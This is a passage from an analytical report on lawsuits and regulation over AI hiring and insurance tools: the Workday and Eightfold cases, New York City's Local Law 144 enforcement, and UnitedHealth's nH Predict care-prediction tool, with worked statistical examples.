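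A false reason for a rejection is a better clue because the applicant can check it. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reports that Jill Hughes, one of the four who joined Mobley, said some employers told her she did not meet a job's minimum requirements when she did. If she is right, her application was misread, but either software or a careless recruiter could have made that mistake.

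Few rejected applicants can draw a conclusion from repeated rejections, as Mobley did. If each application has a 5 per cent chance of success, an applicant needs 59 straight rejections before the probability of such a run by chance falls below 1 in 20. With a 2 per cent chance, she needs 149. Someone who applies for six jobs and hears nothing has no reason to suspect anything. Even a persistent applicant has to notice that the employers share a platform. Nobody seems to have counted the people who could do this. Experts have suggested that lawsuits over such tools are rare partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. The complexity of suing may also put people off.

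Workday has produced evidence against inferring from rejection or silence that an employer used one of the disputed features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two briefs the company filed on 10 November 2026. Applicants who gave statements for the plaintiffs had dealt with 112 employers that had switched on one of these features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says they described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from both groups. If its count is right, more than four in five of those employers could not have used the features against them.

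That weakens any argument from rejection alone, but it does not show that the software didn't discriminate. Suppose a tool halved older applicants' chances of an interview, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. They would fail 98 times in 100 without the tool and 99 times with it, and hardly any of them could see the difference in their own records. To detect it, an investigator would have to compare similarly qualified people across thousands of applications, using the software's labels and the applicants' ages. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company and others do not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

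### Suing the developer

Mobley sued Workday, whose platform the employers shared. Suing the employers would have meant more than 100 lawsuits, and each employer could have defended its own decision separately. He mainly argues that Workday is the employers' agent because they handed part of their traditional hiring work to its software. Judge Lin found this plausible enough in 2024 to let the case continue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, had supported him at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The administration later told the agency to stop using disparate impact, but applicants can still bring such claims themselves.

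Workday's marketing helped Derek Mobley's case against the company. Workday had told employers on its website that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In court, it denied that it recommends applicants or screens them out, and Judge Lin wrote that it had not explained how this was consistent with its statements elsewhere. Developers have to tell employers what their tools can do in order to sell them, so applicants and their lawyers can sometimes learn things from sales material that rejection emails leave out.

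In May 2025, Judge Lin ruled that applicants over 40 were similar enough at this stage to sue Workday together for age discrimination. Workday had argued that they were not, because employers choose which features to use and applicants differ in their qualifications. She ruled that the applicants had sufficiently alleged a common policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. They share the question of whether that system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, even if some employers rely on its results more than others do. The plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations then, and she did not find that the system discriminates.

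She also defined the group as applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. She left open whether "good" counts as a recommendation or only "strong" does.

If these applicants only want a court to stop the practice, they need to show that the software denied them an equal chance to compete and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they would have got the job, so they avoid Dana's problem of proving what would have happened otherwise. Their qualifications may still matter if they seek compensation.

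Suing the developer may also let applicants across the country rely on one state's law. Workday argued that California's discrimination laws do not protect people who live and seek work elsewhere. In June 2026, Judge Lin disagreed, CNA reported, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in their work history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. Workday replied that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", that they assess applicants only on job qualifications, and that it tests them to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

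If Mobley wins, a court could order Workday to change software that many employers use, while a victory over one employer might change only how that employer recruits. But a case against a developer is weaker if its customers use the product in different ways. The disputed features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that most of its customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, and that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood say in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the plaintiffs contend the tools apply common screening logic across employers. If the plaintiffs can't prove that, evidence about one employer's applicants may show little about another's.

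### Telling people that software may have screened them

The federal age discrimination law lets people sue together only if each of them signs up. That is a serious obstacle for someone who doesn't know that software scored her, so the main practical effect of the May 2025 order was to let the lawyers tell her about the case.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period, and that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Judge Lin answered that this estimate did not account for the limits on who could join, and that alleged discrimination against a large number of people is no reason to keep them uninformed. Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had switched on AI features. It also held the applicants' data, although its contracts generally barred it from looking at the data without a court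 order. Judge Lin expected the lawyers to contact people directly and would consider using social media only if that proved impossible.

By August 2025, the judge in the Workday case was leaning towards advertising the lawsuit on social media rather than on Workday's own platform. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) sets out a provisional plan in which applicants would enter the names of the employers they had applied to, because Workday did not want to reveal its customer list. An outside administrator would check those names against a confidential list of employers that had switched on the AI features. Anyone with a match could join the lawsuit, and the lawyers would then ask the employers how the software had assessed that person's application.

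Under this plan, applicants could join without knowing that AI had affected them, as long as they knew they had applied through Workday when they were over 40. The administrator would help determine whether AI had affected them, using a list they were not allowed to see. The plan's weak point was its advertisement on social media, which would reach only people who happened to see it. Workday could have helped to identify the people its software had scored if a court had ordered it to.

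The court approved a notice, and the deadline for joining was 7 March 2026, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that an order of 7 October confirmed more than 15,000 people had joined. Before the notice, the group was Mobley and the four others. The notice brought in people who would not have sued otherwise, but besides informing them, it offered lawyers, an online form and an existing lawsuit to join. A line on a careers page saying that the employer uses AI, as New York City requires of some employers, offers none of these, so it would be wrong to expect a similar response.

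Joining the group did not show that Workday's AI had scored an applicant. Under the August plan, a person could join if an employer she applied to had switched on an AI feature at any time since September 2020, even if it was off when she applied. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and it has asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Workday may be right about many of them, but applicants can't check because Workday and the employers hold the records, and the August plan left the plaintiffs to obtain them. If Judge Lin agrees with Workday, the 15,000 could still sue individually, though few probably would. The applicants argue that cost and complexity make individual cases unrealistic, according to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026).

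In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for permission to bring a class action over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class action can include people who never sign up, so it could protect applicants who do not know that software scored them. Workday opposes this too, saying the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. Judge Lin plans to hear both disputes on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

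### Eightfold's match scores

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another developer, Eightfold, in a California state court in January 2026. Their case doesn't require them to prove discrimination. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold secretly scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" in a job, and that employers often discard those with low scores before anyone reads their applications.

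Kistler, who has worked in product and project management for about 19 years, applied to PayPal in December 2025. The address of the application page contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik applied to Microsoft and had to sign in through a site that she says Eightfold controlled. She received an automated rejection for one job two days after applying. In both cases the web address included the developer's name, which Mobley could not have worked out from the timing of his rejections. But the address did not reveal a score, and most applicants would have no reason to study it.

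Kistler and Bhaumik drew much of the rest of their account from Eightfold's own publications. An engineer's post on its website describes how the model compares a candidate's skills and job titles with those the employer wants, and ranks candidates using the outcomes of tens of millions of past applications. The complaint also cites the company's privacy policy, which lists inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and abilities among the data it may hold. The complaint states only as belief what data Eightfold held on the two women and what scores it gave them.

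The plaintiffs suing Eightfold argue that a match score is a consumer report, like a credit report or a background check. If so, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles an applicant to know about the report in advance and to see and dispute it before an employer rejects her because of it. Eightfold would also have had to get employers to certify that they were following these rules, and the plaintiffs say it did not.

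This approach avoids the evidence problem in Mobley's case. Kistler and Bhaumik don't need the ages of thousands of applicants or a comparison between groups, because even a fair and accurate score could be an unlawful secret report. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of 10,000 applicants could cost a developer between $1 million and $10 million. That would put pressure on the developer to disclose its scores, even if no applicant could show that she had lost a job because of one, but the developer could disclose the scores without improving them.

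Eightfold says that it supplies software for employers' internal use and does not scrape social media, and it has asked the court to dismiss the case. The Act applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others. If an employer runs Eightfold's program only on the CVs it has received, it looks more like an employer making its own assessment than one buying a report. The plaintiffs had already argued that Eightfold draws on much more than the employer's files, including LinkedIn, GitHub and data from other employers. They cite 2024 CFPB guidance that the Act could cover a developer that used such outside data to produce its scores, but a court need not follow it. A court may also have to decide whether it matters how the outside data enter the system, because adding facts about Kistler to her profile is much more like compiling a credit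 file than training a general model on other people's careers is.

A victory for Kistler and Bhaumik could make any discrimination by Eightfold's tools easier to find, even though they have not asked the court to decide whether the tools discriminate. If the score counted as part of the report, applicants who asked for their copies would see their scores. A large enough group could then pool their scores and ages and check whether scores differed by age. These volunteers would not be typical of all applicants, but they would have the combination of scores and ages that, according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert in Mobley's case still lacks.

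## New York City's hiring-tool law and its few complaints

Erin Kistler learned from a web address that Eightfold's software might have scored her. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires some employers to tell applicants beforehand that software will help assess them. The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also handles complaints about matters such as sick leave and hidden fees, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 after two delays. Over the next two years, the department received hardly any complaints under the law. Employers may have been obeying it, or applicants may not have known enough to complain.

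### What an employer must publish and send

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and DCWP's rules let an employer use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website's careers pages. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median.

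An employer can comply with New York City's law however badly its hiring tool does in the required bias audit. The rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which 75 per cent of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25 per cent of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although it might well be violating discrimination law. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not show whether a tool disadvantages applicants over 40, as Derek Mobley says Workday's does.

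The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them. It must tell them that a tool will help assess them and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will consider, but it doesn't have to name the developer. The employer must also disclose what type of data the tool uses, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request. It doesn't have to tell rejected applicants their scores or whether the tool counted against them.

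An employer can send the notice by mail or email, include it in the job posting, or put it on its careers pages. A single notice on the careers pages can serve for everyone who applies later, but an applicant who follows a link from a job board straight to the application form may never see it.

Applicants can ask to be assessed without the tool, but an employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, requires it to make an adjustment. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, if one is available, but the rules state that employers do not have to provide an alternative process. The law firm DLA Piper refers to a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which makes the provision sound stronger than it is.

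A first violation costs up to $500, as does each further violation on the same day, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues calculate in *Null Compliance* (2024) that an employer could owe at most $547,500 for a year, although they note that it isn't clear whether the city would count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting. If an employer thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of getting caught, its expected penalty is about $550 even at that maximum.

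### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

The law covers only software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, an employer does this only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgement. The software must also use machine learning or a similar technique, so a fixed rule that rejects everyone without a driving licence isn't covered.

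Suppose two employers use the same software to choose whom to interview. Each combines its score with a recruiter's rating of the CV and the result of a written test. The first gives the software 34 per cent of the weight and the other two factors 33 per cent each. The second weights all three equally. An applicant gets 20 out of 100 from the software and 80 on both of the others, so her total is 59.6 with the first employer and 60 with the second. Both require 65 for an interview, so both reject her, but both would have interviewed her if the software had also given her 80. The software's score kept her from an interview in both cases, but only the first employer had to audit the software and notify her.

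Many recruiters don't assign weights. A recruiter who reads only the CVs that the software ranks highest can truthfully say that she judged each CV she read herself. But there is a good argument that the employer relied solely on the software to reject the applicants whose CVs she didn't read, although the employer's lawyer could reply that she was free to keep reading.

The employer answers this question itself and doesn't have to report its answer to anyone. Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge that answer under the law. Other places have chosen wider tests. Colorado's is whether a system "materially influence[s]" a decision, and draft rules in Illinois would require notice when AI influences or facilitates a hiring decision, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A wider test makes it harder for an employer to avoid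 the law, but people outside the company still can't see how it uses the software.

### Searching for audits and notices

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students, acting as job seekers, check 391 employers for the required audits and notices. The students found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

Of the 373 employers with no visible audit, 95 per cent of the total, anywhere from none to nearly all could have broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, or used one in a way that the definition does not cover, and others may have sent their notices by email, all of which would be lawful. But some may not have heard of the law, may have used a tool while still looking for an auditor, or may have audited it and kept the results private to reduce their legal risk. Others may have put the documents where the students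 couldn't find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law.

Private emails could explain missing notices, but not missing audits, which employers have to post publicly. At least five employers had posted an audit, but the students could not find a notice from them. These employers may have emailed the notice to applicants, or published the audit voluntarily for a tool that the law did not cover.

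Employers have a reason not to publish a low impact ratio, because it could help someone sue them. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups similarly, or employers with worse results may have kept them private or given the software less weight so that the law no longer applied.

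A later search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, described in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), found more audits. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and ended up with 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software. Some of that software only stores applications, and some ranks people in ways the law doesn't cover, so the gap in auditing may be smaller than these figures suggest.

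As far as Gerchick and colleagues know, the city keeps no central collection of audits. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team could check its data. An applicant might therefore be unable to check whether a tool had become less fair since the previous year.

Many of the audits also lacked demographic information about some applicants, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selected 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, giving women an impact ratio of 0.9. It also assessed 200 people whose sex the employer doesn't know. If half of them were men and half were women, and the tool selected 50 of the men and none of the women, the true selection rates would be 50 per cent for men and 37.5 per cent for women. The ratio would then be 0.75, below the four-fifths line. The rules require an audit to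 include the number of people in the unknown category, but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues found that, under plausible assumptions about the missing data, a tool's impact ratio could often fall below the line.

### What happened to the complaints

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this work when the law passed, and was taking an "education-first approach".

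The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published his findings in December 2025. His staff called 311, the city's general helpline, to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the online instructions did not explain how to file such a complaint.

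The number of real complaints is less certain. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) attributes a total of two to the Comptroller's audit, and a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the same number. Neither is a strong source, and RiskTemplate wrongly claims that employers must grant requests for an alternative process. Neither DLA Piper nor Timko and Schmidt give a total. Timko and Schmidt describe the volume as "extremely low", which is consistent with two, but they also write that many complaints went unresolved, which implies more than two.

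DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which DCWP had not fully investigated. These involved issues such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where the results appeared. DCWP had found the companies' names in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had already published audits. The check therefore gave DCWP no information about employers that had posted nothing.

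In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller acknowledged that DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Wright and colleagues had attributed this partly to the department's lack of power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff disagreed, saying that the law allowed the department to look for violations on its own initiative but that it seldom did so. The text of the law supports the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation without requiring a complaint first.

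### Why so few people complained

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three things an applicant can report an employer for: using a tool without the required audit, not posting the results, and not giving the required notices. To report any of them, she has to know or suspect that the employer used a covered tool. If the employer sent no notice, she did not get the information that would have told her. Even if she learned of the software another way, as Kistler did, she would not know how much weight the employer gave it.

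An applicant who receives a proper notice has no violation of this law to report if the audit is also in order, even if she thinks the tool treated her unfairly. DCWP would therefore receive few complaints if every employer obeyed the law, but it might also receive few if most employers sent no notices.

DCWP receives many more complaints about violations that workers can see for themselves. citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025) reports 206 complaints in 2024 under the Fair Workweek law, which covers matters such as fast-food workers' schedules. Its *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024* (2025) reports 436 about sick leave. A cook knows that his manager changed his shift, and an employee knows that she wasn't paid for a sick day. These workers also have more to gain from complaining because they may recover money, whereas Local Law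 144 provides for a penalty but no payment to the applicant.

Misrouted calls can explain only part of the difference. Suppose that two complaints arrived and that everyone who tried to complain did so by telephone. If one call in four got through, about eight people had called. That share is based on only 12 test calls, according to the vendor's blog post, so the true share could be much lower. But even if only one call in twenty got through, about 40 people would have called in two years, less than a tenth of the number who complained about sick leave in 2024 alone.

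Applicants may also have overlooked or ignored notices. This probably happened at some companies, since a line on a careers page is easy to miss and Wright and colleagues found the documents hard to locate and use. But so few employers had visible notices that this can't be the main explanation unless many employers gave notice by email or post.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But if nearly all employers were complying, the small number of public audits would mean that few used tools the law covers. That is possible. By Workday's count, about 18 per cent of the employers in the Mobley dispute had switched on one of the disputed features. At that rate, about 70 of the 391 employers in the New York study would have used such features, compared with the 18 that posted audits. The other 50 or so might all have given the software too little weight for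 the law to apply. The estimate is rough, because the Workday employers were not a sample of New York's and counting other developers' tools would raise the number.

The evidence best supports the explanation that most applicants received no notice, so they could not connect a rejection with software and complain about it. Some of the few complaints that people did make were then lost because of lost calls. The evidence is much less clear on whether the law allowed employers to give no notice. The 17 possible violations weaken the case for widespread compliance, since they came from companies that had at least tried to publish something. Settling the matter would require taking a random sample of employers with no posted audit, inspecting their software and asking recruiters how they use it.

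### What the department has changed

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, staff training and better records. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to interview employers, watch demonstrations of their tools and review the documentation, which could help it learn how much weight an employer gives a score. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations, so it would have no regular way to choose which employers to question when nobody has complained.

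DCWP gave that answer before its current commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in early 2026. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a much more aggressive department under him. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, which addresses the lack of expertise that Mayuga had described. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces, but the year's most prominent case, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The settlement requires DoorDash to set up a system for workers to send their trip details directly to DCWP. Rejected applicants could not supply similar evidence about a hiring tool, because they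 don't have their scores.

On 1 October 2026, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that a company cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The department has since proposed a consumer protection rule to the same effect. The rule would address a company that admits its software caused a violation but denies responsibility. An employer that considers itself outside Local Law 144 can instead argue that its software did not influence its decisions enough to require a notice.

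The POWER Act, a bill announced in October, would let individuals and nonprofits sue over unfair, deceptive or otherwise unlawful practices. If the council passes it and courts apply it to hiring notices, a nonprofit could investigate employers and bring a case without waiting for DCWP. The department could also widen the definition, since the narrow test comes from its own rules. However, DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no changes on hiring tools. The changes it plans to the chapter containing those rules concern hidden fees, subscriptions, tax preparers and funeral costs.

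## UnitedHealth's care predictions and patients' appeals

An American patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing-home care can appeal because she still can't walk, even if she doesn't suspect that software was involved. Patients file hundreds of thousands of appeals against insurers each year. A rejected job applicant in New York, by contrast, has to suspect that software assessed her before she can complain under Local Law 144.

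Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer covers them. After leaving hospital, a patient may need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer has to pay only while she needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere, for example at home.

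UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, leaves much of this work to its subsidiary naviHealth, which it bought in 2020. It renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). naviHealth developed nH Predict, the tool at the centre of *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit by patients and their families.

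### What nH Predict estimates

The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes a tool that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long she will stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes this process similarly and adds that the tool also estimates how much function she will regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

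An accurate estimate of this kind can still be a bad limit on care. Suppose the tool finds 100 similar patients, half of whom left within 17 days, and estimates a stay of 17 days. That is a sensible guess, but the other 50 stayed longer, so an insurer that stopped paying for everyone's care on day 17 might cut off half its patients too early. Past stays may also be a poor guide to what patients needed. If some of the 100 went home on day 17 because an insurer had stopped paying, their records would shorten the next estimate.

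### Whether the estimate ends the care

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used the estimate in place of a doctor's judgement. They allege that naviHealth set employees a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the tool's estimates. On a 20-day estimate, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so the target makes more sense as an average across many patients. An employee could then let one patient stay ten days beyond the estimate, but would have to cut ten days from other patients' stays.

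UnitedHealth denies this. When the case began, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In its 2026 memorandum, the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The tool helps families and staff prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging care at home.

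The company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. The tool could therefore affect coverage even if no doctor saw its estimate. For example, two patients might each need 30 days. The tool estimates 15 days for the first, so her coordinator reviews her on days 15, 20 and 25. It estimates 25 days for the second, who has one review, on day 25. If each review carries a 10 per cent chance that a doctor wrongly ends coverage, the first patient has a 27 per cent chance of losing it too soon, compared with 10 per cent for the second. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the final schedule. That would weaken this effect but might not remove it.

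The best evidence of a change comes from a Senate investigation described in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The investigators found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and review procedures as well as its software, and the increase alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

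### What patients and doctors were told

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth began paying for his care in a nursing facility on 1 July and stopped on about 20 July. It wrote that "more inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary" and that there was a recommended plan for a safe discharge. The passage quoted in the complaint does not indicate that a prediction was used. His family appealed repeatedly without success and, they say, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

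The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth rarely if ever showed its nH Predict reports to patients or their doctors, and that employees refused requests for them on the grounds that the information was proprietary. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that after each denial she asked which doctor had made the decision, but UnitedHealth would not tell her. UnitedHealth denies the allegation about withheld reports and says the tool gives information to members, families and nursing facilities.

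These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A coordinator could tell a family to expect a discharge in about 17 days without mentioning that software had produced the number or that her own targets depended on it. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs templates of its reports and denial notices. The templates should show what patients could have learned from these documents, but not how many patients received the reports.

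The public learned about the tool from people who encountered it at work. An employee of a small nursing home tipped off Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. The reporters then used internal sources, confidential company documents and court records. Their first article, in March 2023, began with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she could leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation page. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, also relied on the tool, so the problem STAT described was not confined to UnitedHealth.

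STAT described the patients as unaware of the algorithms and unable to question them, in a passage that Northeast Agent's *Denied by AI* reposted on an insurance forum. A nursing home is better placed to become suspicious, because it sees many patients lose their coverage and can compare the dates. UnitedHealth's employees knew more, and KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024) reports that some of them told Herman the algorithm created a "moral crisis". The tool's accuracy was hard to check because naviHealth had published no scientific study of how it performed in practice, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

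The lawsuit followed in November 2023, on the day STAT published another investigation of UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs cite STAT for the 1 per cent target, the database of six million patients and many other details of how the tool works. Their letters and medical records could show that UnitedHealth had stopped paying, but the plaintiffs needed STAT's reporting to connect the denials with nH Predict.

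### Appealing without knowing about the software

A Medicare Advantage patient who loses coverage for a nursing stay can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews the insurer's decision. If she loses, she can ask it to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. At every stage she argues about her condition, so a therapist's note that she can't stand unaided is good evidence for her, whether a doctor or a model misjudged her.

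The appeals procedure worked the first time Kell used it. She had badly injured her leg, and surgeons had immobilised it with a metal frame. UnitedHealth ended her coverage after about two weeks in a nursing facility. On 27 September 2023, the outside reviewer decided that ending it was not appropriate and reinstated her coverage. By her account, UnitedHealth had sent a second denial the day before. She appealed against the later denials too, lost, and paid about $10,000 herself. When she needed nursing care again after another operation that November, she went home instead because she expected more denials.

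The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth deliberately issues a new denial after each successful appeal, until the patient gives up or loses. UnitedHealth denies this. A new denial can be legitimate, because a patient who needed care in September may have recovered by October. But the patient has to appeal each new denial, so a successful appeal may extend coverage by only a few days.

Not everyone who has grounds for an appeal can make one. UnitedHealth refused to pay for Darlene Buckner's rehabilitation just after she had open-heart surgery. A hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. Frank Perry's wife, a physician, called UnitedHealth to dispute one of the denials he received and eventually got him a place. A patient recovering alone from a stroke may have nobody to dispute a denial for her. She may also owe the full bill if she stays in the facility during an appeal and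 loses.

### How many appeal, and how many win

The complaint alleges that about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal and that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed. Neither figure is well supported. The first comes from a study of plans that people under 65 buy on the public insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. The plaintiffs state the second only "upon information and belief", meaning they have reason to believe it but do not claim to know it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies that any such figure shows that nH Predict is inaccurate.

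KFF, a health policy research organisation, has better figures, although they cover every kind of treatment that needs an insurer's approval in advance. Its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025. Patients or their doctors seldom appealed, but insurers overturned 67 per cent of the denials that were appealed, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*, which cites the same analysis.

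The latest precise appeal rate is for 2024. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, and patients or doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Of the 2024 appeals, 80.7 per cent succeeded at least in part. Appeals were uncommon, but more than 50 times as common as the complaint alleges. The apparent fall in the success rate between 2024 and 2025 may not be real, because KFF took the 2025 figures from large insurers' websites and the earlier ones from data insurers had reported to the government.

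UnitedHealth denied 12.8 per cent of requests for treatment approval in 2024, the highest share among the insurers KFF compared, while Elevance denied 4.2 per cent. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), from an association of osteopathic internists, also reports 1.0 requests per UnitedHealth member and 3.0 per Elevance member, which works out at about 13 denials per 100 members at both companies. Elevance's lower rate may only mean that it requires approval for more treatments that it nearly always allows.

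*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports higher numbers for nursing stays. It says federal investigators found that insurers reversed about 95 per cent of the denials that patients appealed, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had handled the request. That small difference gives little reason to single out naviHealth's software. UnitedHealth says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using nH Predict for requests made in advance, so some of the requests naviHealth handled may not have involved the tool.

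### Why 90 per cent reversed does not mean 90 per cent wrong

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, a figure they base on reversed denials. But people choose whether to appeal, and those with strong cases may appeal more often. In each row of this invented table, an insurer denies care to 1,000 patients, 100 appeal and 90 win. For simplicity, the reviewer is always right.

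| Wrong denials | Share of them appealed | Correct denials | Share of them appealed | Appeals won | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% | 700 | about 1.4% | 90 of 100 | 30% |
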